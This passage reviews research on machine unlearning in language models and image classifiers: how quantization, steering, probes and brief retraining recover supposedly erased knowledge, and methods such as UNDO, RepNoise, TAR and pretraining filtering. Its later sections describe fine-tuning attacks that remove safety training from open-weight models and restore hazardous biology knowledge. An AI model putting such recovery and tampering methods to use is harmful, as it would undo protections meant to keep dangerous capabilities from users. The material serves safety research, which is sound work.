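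In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) rounded the weights of models that had unlearned either news articles or the Harry Potter novels. When the unlearning method protected the retain set, the models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the novels matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

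| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with retain-set penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Control, not fine-tuned on the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

The control's score barely moved, so rounding doesn't make a model better at reciting the novels in general. Nor could it have supplied the text, because this kind of rounding uses nothing but the weights. In the notation used earlier for single facts, where $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning and $Y$ is the correct answer,

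$$I(Q(U(\theta));\,Y) \;\le\; I(U(\theta);\,Y)$$

Any knowledge of the novels in the rounded model was therefore already in the unlearned model's weights. Two other, more elaborate rounding methods, which adjust to a sample of general text, gave similar results.

Unlearning changes the weights only slightly because developers want to protect the rest of the model. Standard unlearning benchmarks use learning rates of about $10^{-5}$ or lower, whereas Llama 3 8B had a peak rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in ordinary training. Penalties for changing the model's output on the retain set also keep the weights close to their starting values. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) reports that in a Llama model with 1 billion weights, only 0.7% of the updated weights under gradient difference, and 0.9% under a version of NPO, had moved by at least half a 4-bit rounding step. Rounding the unlearned model's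 weights to 4 bits therefore almost restores the original model.

This is some of the clearest evidence that unlearning can leave knowledge in place. The models had also learned these texts by fine-tuning, and knowledge learned that way tends to be easier to remove than knowledge learned in pretraining.

### Methods that survive rounding

The obvious remedy is to change the weights more. Zhang and colleagues proposed a method called SURE, which raises the learning rate but updates only the parts of the network most involved in producing the forget set. When used with gradient ascent on the novels, SURE cut the score after 4-bit rounding from 75.6 to 16.4. But the rounded model's score on material it should have kept also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5, and the method was very sensitive to its settings.

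*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) imitates rounding errors during unlearning and updates only the layers that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. After 4-bit rounding, its gradient-ascent model scored 33.0 on questions about the forgotten news articles, compared with 50.9 for ordinary gradient ascent and 36.0 for a control that had not trained on those articles. On the articles it should have remembered, it scored 38.9, compared with 46.5 for the control. *KUDA* (2026), which unlearns by shifting a model's activations, also reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits. Newer methods can largely prevent rounding from restoring forgotten knowledge, though often with some loss of the model's other knowledge.

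Unlearning that survives rounding of the model's weights may still leave the knowledge in place. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) freeze the original weights and use LoRA to train added weights that do the unlearning. They then merge the two sets and round the result. The unlearning persists because the added weights change the original ones enough to make them round to different values. But anyone who had the added weights could recover the original model by subtracting them from the merged weights before rounding.

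A very low score can be a sign of incomplete removal. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), an unlearned model's continuations of the forgotten news articles scored 5.8, while those of a control that had not trained on the articles scored 20.1. The unlearned model therefore reproduced less of the text than a model that had never seen it. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) found that gradient ascent and NPO overshoot in this way even with the best of 32 settings. Other methods move the model back towards its state before it learned the material. At the same level of forgetting, their predictions were about twice as close to those of the never-taught model.

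### A direction that works across languages

Activations are another place to look for suppressed knowledge. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated the TOFU questions about invented authors into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught models the facts in one language, then trained them, in the same language or another, to answer "I don't know" to questions about 1% of the authors.

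Unlearning in one language sometimes had little effect on facts the model had learned in another. A Qwen model that had learned the facts in English scored 93 on English questions before unlearning. Unlearning in English lowered the score by 90 points, but unlearning in German lowered it by only 17 and in Chinese by 7. Unlearning carried over better between some other pairs of languages. A model taught in Turkish lost 55 of its 99 points in Turkish after unlearning in English.

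Multilingual models seem to represent meaning in a form shared across languages in their middle layers, then turn it into the words of one language in later layers. Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning left the early and middle layers largely intact and mostly changed the later ones. They then compared activations before and after unlearning and identified a single direction in which the activations had shifted. Reversing that shift while the model ran, without changing its weights, brought back 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma-2-9B. The same direction worked across languages.

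This evidence is slightly weaker than the rounding results, because the researchers found the direction using a model that could still answer the questions. But they applied the same shift to every question, and the answers differ between questions, so most of the specific information must have come from the unlearned model.

The main experiments used a form of unlearning that closely resembles refusal training, so their results may overstate how reversible other unlearning methods are. The other half of the Qwen model's knowledge may have been destroyed, or it may be hidden in a way that one direction doesn't reverse.

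### A network small enough to read

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, avoided some of this uncertainty by working with networks so simple that they could see each concept in the weights. Each network had two layers and learned to judge whether a logical formula was true. A short formula of this kind is

$$(a \wedge b \wedge c \wedge d) \vee (e \wedge f \wedge g \wedge h)$$

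Each letter is a variable that is true or false, $\wedge$ means "and", and $\vee$ means "or". The formula is true if all the variables in at least one bracketed clause are true. Each clause stands in for a concept, and the network stores it as a visible group of large weights in the first layer.

The researchers used three methods to make networks unlearn a clause. The first, gradient ascent, works as it does in language models. The second, the task-vector method, trains a copy of the network more heavily on the clause, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. The third, distillation, trains a new network from random weights to imitate the original on data that leaves out the clause. For each method, the researchers chose settings that reduced detection of the clause to zero in a tuning experiment while preserving detection of the other clauses.

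Cosine distance measured how much the stored pattern had changed, with 0 meaning that the weights point in the same direction as before and 1 that they are at right angles. The networks were then retrained to see how many epochs, or passes through the data, they needed to detect the clause again in 80% of the cases where it was true. Training stopped after 60 epochs.

| Method | Change in stored pattern | Retrained on the missing clause | On all clauses | On other clauses only |
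|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 | 9 | 37, in 46% of runs |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 | 10 | 14, in 83% of runs |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 | Not reached | Not reached |

After gradient ascent or task-vector unlearning, the stored clause was almost unchanged. It could return even when the network was retrained only on clauses that shared no variables with it. Kodama and colleagues also found that, when the network was retrained this way after task-vector unlearning, its weights moved almost entirely back along the path that unlearning had taken, whereas random drift would have gone in other directions. The pattern was similar but less consistent after gradient ascent.

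The distilled network is a rough control because it started from random weights and never trained on the missing clause. The 80% target counts only correct detections, so a network could reach it by learning to answer "true" more readily. This may explain why the distilled network passed when it trained on only examples of the missing clause but failed when it trained on all of them. But if that tendency alone had explained the recoveries on other clauses, the distilled network should have passed on those clauses too, and it never did.

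In this small setting, two of the unlearning methods inhibited a concept without removing it. A language model stores far more concepts in overlapping sets of weights, and nobody can identify them in the same way.

### When activations change

For large models, researchers usually compare activations instead. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, used four measures to separate reversible from irreversible forgetting:

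$$\text{reversible:}\quad E(\theta_u) \ll E(\theta_r) \approx E(\theta_0)$$
$$\text{irreversible:}\quad E(\theta_u) \approx E(\theta_r) \ll E(\theta_0)$$

$E$ is the model's score, and $\theta_0$, $\theta_u$ and $\theta_r$ are its weights originally, after unlearning and after brief retraining. Two of the measures use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main directions in which a layer's activations vary. PCA similarity compares those directions before and after unlearning, and PCA shift measures how far the activations have moved. Fisher information measures how strongly each weight affects the model's predictions. The fourth measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares which texts a layer treats as similar. In its common linear form it is

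$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \;\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

$X$ and $Y$ are tables of a layer's activations before and after unlearning, with one row per text and each column centred on zero. The bars denote a table's overall size. CKA is 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation or a change of scale, and 0 if they are uncorrelated.

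In one test, the language model Yi-6B went through 100 successive rounds of gradient ascent. At a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, its accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 9.1%, and retraining brought it back to 80.0%. At $3 \times 10^{-5}$, accuracy fell to zero and retraining restored it only to 2.1%. The outputs collapsed at both rates, but the activations largely kept their structure when the forgetting was reversible and lost it when it was not.

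The irreversible collapse also affected the retain set, where accuracy fell from 65.5% to zero and recovered only to 1.8%. Xu and colleagues reserve the plain term "irreversible forgetting" for a lasting loss confined to the forget set, and none of their main results for Yi-6B meets that standard. Their measures can distinguish an intact model from a badly damaged one, but these tests don't show that the measures can detect the removal of one capability without damage to the others.

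Large changes in a model's activations may not bring it closer to a model that was never taught the material. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, used eight methods to make image classifiers unlearn a fifth of their training data, then compared them with classifiers trained without that data. Using photographs of flowers, they measured how many of the never-taught models' features were missing from the original and unlearned models. The original model scored 0.049, and the unlearned models scored between 0.050 and 0.160. By this measure, none of the methods moved the model closer to the never-taught ones, and most moved it further away.

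Dolgova and colleagues also proved that removing a tiny share of the data can lead a retrained model to learn a feature the original never had. In their example, a model trained on the full data learns a shortcut, but one trained without a small group of examples learns a different rule. A model's distance from the original is therefore a poor measure of erasure. However, their experiments removed individual images rather than a whole skill.

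### Probes and restored features

A probe that detects a forgotten concept in a model's activations can also mislead, because researchers have to train it on labelled examples of that concept, which reintroduces the target data. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, probed image classifiers that had unlearned whole classes. One unlearning method trained the model to give random labels to images from those classes, which reduced its accuracy on them to 1% or less. The table shows how accurately a probe recognised the same classes.

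| Forgotten classes | Original | Random labels | Never taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 94.0% | 92.5% | 77.4% |
| 1 of 100 (CIFAR-100) | 75.0% | 79.0% | 85.2% |
| 20 of 200 (Tiny ImageNet) | 66.1% | 57.8% | 30.4% |

In the middle row, the probe did best on the control, a model that had never seen the class. Features learned from other objects were enough to distinguish the class. A high probe score is evidence of surviving knowledge only if it clearly exceeds the control's score, as it does in the bottom row.

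Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested what survives by restoring parts of the original model's activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. They picked out the features specific to one class and pushed them towards their original values:

$$\hat{h}_j = h_j^{\text{unl}} + \alpha\,\bigl(h_j^{\text{orig}} - h_j^{\text{unl}}\bigr)$$

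Here $h_j^{\text{orig}}$ and $h_j^{\text{unl}}$ are the strengths of feature $j$ in the original and unlearned models. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula would copy the original value, but Jang and colleagues used $\alpha = 10$. If a feature had a strength of 2 originally and 0.5 after unlearning, they set it to 15.5.

When Jang and colleagues restored the features for birds at the ninth layer, a model made to unlearn birds with random labels went from recognising none of them to recognising all of them. Most of the other unlearning methods also allowed substantial recovery at some layer. But so did the control, a pretrained model fine-tuned on everything except birds, which went from zero to 99.6%. Jang and colleagues attribute this to features left over from pretraining on a much larger set of images. The test also inserts an amplified signal from a model that recognises birds, so it supplies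 part of what it is meant to detect. High recovery shows that the later layers can still respond to this signal, but not that the unlearned model could produce it by itself.

Only one method, which resets some of the layers, showed no recovery at any layer tested, and Jang and colleagues count this as deletion. They may be right, but the reset layers may simply no longer process the restored features in the same way, even if earlier layers still contain useful information about birds. A failed probe is similarly ambiguous, because the knowledge may be stored in a form the probe can't detect.

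### The shape of ignorance

Many of these tests need the original model for comparison. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) propose one that needs only the model being examined. They give the model a question about a concept, repeat the question with the identifying names replaced, and subtract the second set of activations from the first. These differences should point in similar directions across questions if the model knows the concept, and scatter if it doesn't.

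To measure the scatter, they divide the questions into ten groups, find the average direction in each, and compare every pair of groups:

$$\text{scatter} = 2 - 2\bar{c}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average cosine between directions. It is 1 if they all agree and 0 if they are at right angles, so an average of 0.9 gives a scatter of 0.2 and an average of 0.1 gives 1.8. In all ten language models tested, questions about Harry Potter scattered less than questions about TOFU's invented authors, by an average of 1.2. Some of this gap may come from the questions themselves. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while the hundred TOFU questions must cover at least five unrelated authors.

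After gradient ascent, a Llama 3 model's answers had no overlap with the correct ones, but the scatter of its activations was almost the same as before. RMU, which targets activations directly, changed their geometry more but didn't erase the signs of knowledge. Gradient ascent was also the only method that reduced recovery through steering to near chance in all three models tested. Knowledge could thus appear erased in both a model's answers and a steering test while the model's activations still had the pattern of one that knows the subject.

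The relationship between scattered activations and recoverable knowledge depended on the recovery method. Across 44 to 45 unlearned models, those with more scatter tended to recover less when the prompt included worked examples (correlation −0.51), but all these recoveries were close to zero, so the differences were small. Recovery through steering and through prompts optimised to extract the answer tended to be greater in models with more dispersed activations, with correlations of +0.48 and +0.45 for related measures of dispersion. Peleg and colleagues suggest that dispersed activations give these attacks more directions to exploit, but they have not tested this explanation.

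## Removing more from a trained model

Ordinary unlearning leaves most weights close to their pretrained values, which helps explain why rounding the weights or briefly retraining the model can bring knowledge back. Several groups have tried to change the model much more, by rebuilding it from its own answers, damaging its weights, or pushing them away from their original values. Others have tried to make the model hard to retrain, even if it still contains the knowledge.

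### Identical outputs, different capabilities

In their experiment on English and Korean, Lee and colleagues tested the best result that output-based unlearning could achieve. The bilingual model learned to match the English-only model's outputs, but it still relearned Korean faster than the English-only model learned it at each of ten learning rates, whereas a new network trained to match the same outputs did not. The models had 100 million weights, and the relearning took only 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean in the bilingual model's original training.

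A second experiment, with models of 300 million weights, had the same result for arithmetic. A model that knew all four operations learned to imitate one taught only addition and subtraction, but it still recovered multiplication and division quickly.

This can happen because training on outputs stops once the outputs are right. Suppose one part of a model computes $s(x)$, the result of a skill, and a single weight $g$ controls how much of it reaches the output:

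$$f(x) = g\,s(x)$$

Training that penalises the square of $f(x)$ can remove the skill from the output by shrinking $g$. The pressure on the weights inside $s$ is proportional to $g^2$, so it falls by a factor of 10,000 as $g$ goes from 1 to 0.01, and the skill can survive almost unchanged. Later training then only has to raise $g$ to restore the skill. In a new network, $s$ is random, so raising $g$ achieves nothing until training has built the skill. Real models are far more complicated, but there too, two networks can give the same answers even though one needs much less training to give different ones.

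### Rebuilding a model from its answers

A developer who wants to remove a skill usually doesn't have a model that was never taught it, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. They trained a new network, the student, from random weights to imitate the teacher. This is distillation, which developers already use to turn large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

The student trained on the same mixture of English and Korean as the original model, but it was trained to match the teacher's probability for each possible next token, not to predict the token that actually came next. Entropy maximisation had raised the teacher's loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, about what a model would get by guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. The teacher's loss on English had barely changed, from 4.94 to 4.99. The student could therefore learn English from the teacher but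 very little Korean, although half the text was Korean.

All the students relearned the missing skill more slowly than their teachers, and some took nearly as long as a model that had never been taught it. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher was poor. That teacher scored only 62% on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of multiplication and division right. The teacher made by entropy maximisation scored 80% on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division.

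This approach needs less labelling than filtering the pretraining data, but it doesn't save computation. Filtering requires classifying all the data, while the unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01% of it. The student trained for as many steps as the original model.

### Damage and repair

To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model instead of starting again from a new network:

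$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta$ is the unlearned model's weights, $N$ is a set of random values like those in an untrained network, and $\beta$ scales them. The damaged model $\theta'$ is then trained to imitate the undamaged one, its teacher. Training stops when the damaged model regains 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained skills or has gone through the pretraining data once.

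The setting $\alpha$ controls how much of the old network remains. At $\alpha = 0$ the weights don't change, and the skill returns as easily as after ordinary unlearning. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the student is a new random network. At intermediate settings, the new weight is a mix of the two. If a weight is 0.5, its random counterpart is 0.2, $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. Most of the damage at these settings comes from shrinking the weights, and $\beta$ made much less difference to the results than $\alpha$ did.

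Lee and colleagues measured resistance to relearning on a scale set by two other models:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{never taught}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

$P$ is each model's performance on the removed skill after the same retraining. If the unlearned model returns to 80%, the never-taught model reaches 20% and the UNDO model reaches 35%, the robustness is (35 − 80)/(20 − 80) = 0.75.

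Robustness to relearning Korean rose roughly in line with the amount of repair, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ made a noticeable difference. Arithmetic needed an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model that was never taught the capability, using 60–80% of the compute needed to retrain from scratch. It also resisted relearning better than several other methods after both 40 and 500 steps.

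The saving is smaller than it sounds because Lee and colleagues measured compute in training steps, which leaves out running the teacher. By the usual estimate, a teacher of the same size adds about a third to the computation in each step, so little or none of the saving would remain at the upper end of the range. The figure also leaves out the compute used to train the original model. A developer who knew in advance which skill to exclude, and could find all the relevant data, would use less compute by filtering that data out before training. UNDO is more useful when the model already exists or nobody can label the whole training set.

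UNDO is also much less proven on a full-sized model. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights, after unlearning either biology or cybersecurity from the WMDP collection. They retrained the models under seven sets of conditions, with several learning rates for each, and counted the strongest recovery. UNDO consistently slowed relearning compared with unlearning alone. But it lowered scores on the MMLU exam by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability.

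These tests used $\alpha = 0.25$ because the team could not repair heavier damage. The original model scored 55% on MMLU. After repair, the damaged model scored 49% with $\alpha = 0.25$ and 37% with $\alpha = 0.35$. With $\alpha = 0.6$, which had worked well on the small models, it scored 25%, the same as guessing. Repair used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion in Gemma's pretraining. At $\alpha = 0.6$, repairing the small models had taken about 35% of their pretraining data for Korean (equivalent to 700 billion tokens for Gemma) and 20% for arithmetic.

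Lee and colleagues expect that a company with the original data and enough computing power could do the repair properly. This is plausible but untested, and there is no version of Gemma that was never taught the skill to compare against. By the relearning standard, the evidence supports destruction of the skill in the small models, but only slower relearning in Gemma.

A company that already plans to distil a large model could make it unlearn the dangerous skill first at little extra cost. The company would still have to protect the large model's weights, which may retain the skill.

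### Recovery without the forgotten examples

Recovery is easier to study in image classifiers, because retraining them from scratch is practical. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They chose 500 of the least typical aeroplane images as the forget set. A classifier recognises a typical aeroplane whether or not it trained on that picture, so typical images reveal little about forgetting. A model retrained without the 500 atypical images classified just under half of them correctly.

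Several unlearning methods also brought accuracy on these images down to around 50%. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the unlearned models further on only the retained images. With some methods, including circuit breaking and training on random labels, accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100%. The retrained model, used as a control, stayed just below 50%, which shows that the retained images could not have taught the models to recognise the forgotten ones. This rules out re-teaching more firmly than most relearning tests on language models can.

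A common privacy test, which predicts whether a model trained on a given image, did not detect that the forgotten images could be recovered. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The test was right 52.2% of the time for the retrained model, 55.0% for circuit breaking, and 51.6% for SCRUB, a method that pushes the model's outputs on the forget set away from the original ones. Yet further training on retained images restored the forgotten images almost completely with both unlearning methods. Rounding the weights did not restore them, unlike in the language models that Zhang and colleagues tested, so a method that withstands one recovery test may not withstand another.

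### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that the vulnerable models had not moved far enough from the original. They checked this in two ways. The first was the ordinary straight-line distance between the two sets of weights. The second was linear mode connectivity, which concerns the models that lie between them:

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$$

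As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, every weight moves in a straight line from its value in the original model to its value in the unlearned one. If a weight is 2 in the original and 4 in the unlearned model, it is 3 at the midpoint. Two models are linearly connected if all the blends between them still work well. If accuracy collapses partway, a barrier separates the models, which suggests that they solve the task in different ways.

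The retrained model had a barrier between it and the original, even though both had started from the same random weights, while SCRUB's model had none. Models that were harder to restore tended to lie further from the original, and some also had a barrier. Distance from the original predicted resistance to restoration more reliably than the presence of a barrier did.

This led to three new unlearning methods. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight, then trains on the retained images. Weight Dist Reg trains on those images while directly maximising the distance from the original weights. Connectivity-based fine-tuning creates a barrier by raising the loss at the midpoint between the two models, but it was less effective than the other two on CIFAR-10. The table shows results on Imagenette, a collection of larger photographs, again with unusual images as the forget set. The last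 column gives accuracy on new images after the further training.

| Model | Forgotten images, before further training | After training on retained images only | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 67.5% | 63.5% | 86.4% |
| SCRUB | 85.7% | 93.4% | 86.5% |
| Weight Distortion | 74.0% | 78.9% | 84.7% |
| Weight Dist Reg | 84.4% | 73.9% | 84.3% |

The new methods ended much closer to the control than SCRUB did, but they didn't match it. They also lowered general accuracy by about two points. Weight Distortion is also fast. On CIFAR-10, one pass of unlearning limited later recovery to 61%, while the original training took 300 passes. When the team used the same settings on a network about twice as large, Weight Dist Reg became vulnerable again.

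A model's distance from its original weights helps to predict recovery, but it doesn't measure how much was erased, because very different weights can compute the same function. Dolgova and colleagues' classifiers moved away from the original without getting closer to a never-taught model. Weight Distortion probably works because its noise is large enough to destroy some of what the weights encode, and because the repair data doesn't include the forgotten images.

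*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* spreads the damage over the whole unlearning process. At each step, its method replaces a small share of every weight with a fresh random value, while training lowers the loss on the retain set and raises it on the forget set. If each step kept 99.9% of the old value, about 37% of the original would remain after 1,000 steps. The paper measures success by adding up the model's excess error as it relearns:

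$$\text{delay} = \sum_{t=0}^{K} \bigl[\,\text{error}_t - \text{error}_{\text{final}}\,\bigr]$$

If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.3, then 0.1, then 0, the delay is their sum, 0.9. The method tries to make the delay as large as possible. This is a questionable target because even a model that was never taught the material has a finite delay, and any delay beyond that is obstruction. The paper proves that, under simplifying assumptions, the delay cannot exceed the excess loss on the forgotten data multiplied by the condition number, which is the ratio between the steepest and gentlest curvature of the loss. A developer could raise the condition number by making the weights hard to train while leaving the knowledge in them.

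### Making harmful fine-tuning harder

Two methods from 2024 aimed to protect open-weight models directly against harmful fine-tuning. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, introduced RepNoise, which combines three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{harmless}} \;-\; \beta\,\ell_{\text{harmful}} \;+\; \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}}$$

The first term keeps the model good at harmless text, and the second makes harmful text less probable. The third pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise, layer by layer, and is meant to remove the information that later training would need. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned protected and unprotected versions of a Llama-2 chat model on harmful questions and answers, then used a classifier to score the models' answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). These are the results at the highest of three learning rates.

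| Model | Before | After 1,000 examples | After 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Untrained network | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

The last row shows why these results are not evidence of erasure. An untrained network, which contains no harmful knowledge, learned to produce text that the classifier scored as harmful. Rosati and colleagues set this control aside because such a network only mimics its training data. But if RepNoise had only removed information, its model should have been able to learn the same mimicry. The model's much lower score suggests that something in its weights was obstructing the training.

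TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced, makes resistance to fine-tuning an explicit goal. The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning or refusal training. The program then repeatedly simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the starting weights so that the attacks fail:

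$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a}\bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\bigr] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

$a$ is a simulated attack and $a(\theta)$ is the weights it produces. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the safeguard still works after the attack, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over attacks. The second loss protects general ability.

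In an early version of this training, Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for a high loss on harmful text during the simulated attack. The loss rose sharply for the first few steps and then quickly fell, so the attack still succeeded. They replaced this objective with one that maximises entropy, which made the attack fail throughout. They tested the model against up to 26 kinds of attack and reported that it resisted hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

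Neither version of the objective requires the knowledge to disappear. Weights that still contain it but are hard to train from would satisfy either version equally well, at least against the simulated attacks.

### How the defences fared in other hands

Deeb and Roger had already found that a longer search for training settings brought a RepNoise model's accuracy back to that of the fine-tuned original. Lee and colleagues found that RepNoise resisted some relearning conditions but failed under others. They also note that a few of the attacks in TAR's own evaluation fully restored the model's performance. After a short search, they found no settings for TAR that kept general ability at a reasonable level. When Siddiqui and colleagues added TAR to three unlearning methods for image classifiers, it provided no further resistance.

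*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test so far, applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences. For each combination of model and attack, it tried 40 sets of training settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, by no more than 10%. This limit matters because tampering can make a model both compliant and incompetent. Without the limit, one model's score fell from 59% to 18%.

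They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how far each answer complied and how specific and convincing it was. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's highest score under attack from 0.88 to 0.76. However, the TAR model scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Of that loss, 0.08 came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

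The team also built its own defended models using seven methods, including TAR. Most were about as easy to corrupt as the undefended models. The defences did better against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences may therefore help against careless or lightly contaminated fine-tuning, but they fail against a determined attacker.

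These tests measured refusals rather than hazardous knowledge, so they don't directly test TAR's claims about unlearning. But they fit a wider pattern. A review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best result in tests by other teams was several hundred. Step counts are only a rough guide because the models, data and batch sizes all vary, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) notes in comparing earlier attacks. The gap probably exists because a defence's designers mostly test it against attacks they have thought of, and an outsider can search for others.

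### Smaller, more precise changes

Some newer methods try to make unlearning last without large-scale damage. *SHRED* (2026) trains a model to imitate its own outputs after lowering the scores of tokens it should forget. In one test, a model unlearned 400 questions about TOFU's invented authors and was then retrained on 40 of them for 200 steps. The paper reports that the model resisted relearning. It uses a model that had never learned the 400 answers for comparison, which is the right control because it shows how much the 40 examples teach by themselves. The facts came from fine-tuning, though, so success doesn't show that the method would work on knowledge from pretraining.

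*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) introduced one of the additions that later helped Xiao and colleagues' models resist retraining. The paper divides unlearning into a first phase, which lasts while the loss on the retain set stays within 0.1% of its starting value, and a second, which begins when the loss rises further. Across 50 unlearning runs followed by the same fine-tuning attack, what the models forgot in the first phase mostly stayed forgotten, but the attack usually restored what they forgot in the second.

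This seems to contradict Siddiqui and colleagues, whose most resistant models had the lowest general accuracy. A possible explanation is that training on ordinary data repairs general damage, which also reverses any forgetting that depended on that damage. Large-scale noise avoids this only if it destroys so much that training has to build something new instead of repairing what was there. CIR avoids it by doing almost no general damage.

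CIR would need far less compute than UNDO if its results hold up. But all 50 runs were tested with the same attack, and Xiao and colleagues' theory suggests that knowledge may return slowly even if it is only hidden along low-variance directions. The evidence that UNDO destroys knowledge is stronger, because Lee and colleagues compared its models with ones that had never learned the skill, although they could do so only for small models.

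## Keeping a capability out of pretraining

Filtering acts earlier than any of these methods. The developer removes material on the unwanted subject from the pretraining text, so the finished model has nothing to unlearn. A perfectly filtered model would be the never-taught model that relearning tests use as a control, so its relearning ratio would be 1 by definition and couldn't show how safe it is. Its safety depends on how much suitable text someone would need to teach it the missing capability, and on whether they would have to train it at all.

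### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights, aiming to keep out the kind of biology that the WMDP questions cover. They trained each model from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialist material.

The filter's first stage flagged every training document that contained at least two key terms, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. In the second stage, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. The first stage cleared 91.58% of the documents, so the classifier processed only the rest and used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

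The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final stage. A weaker filter did the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed only 4.96%. Filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice, so that every model had the same number of training tokens.

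Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so a model can do well on them without knowing the biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test, they left the list of options out of the prompt and compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer separately. Filtered models scored no better than chance on this second test, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

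The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the same 24,453 documents for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles with no particular connection to biology. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. Fine-tuning on harmless text can revive suppressed knowledge, as Doshi and Stickland found, but not knowledge the model never had.

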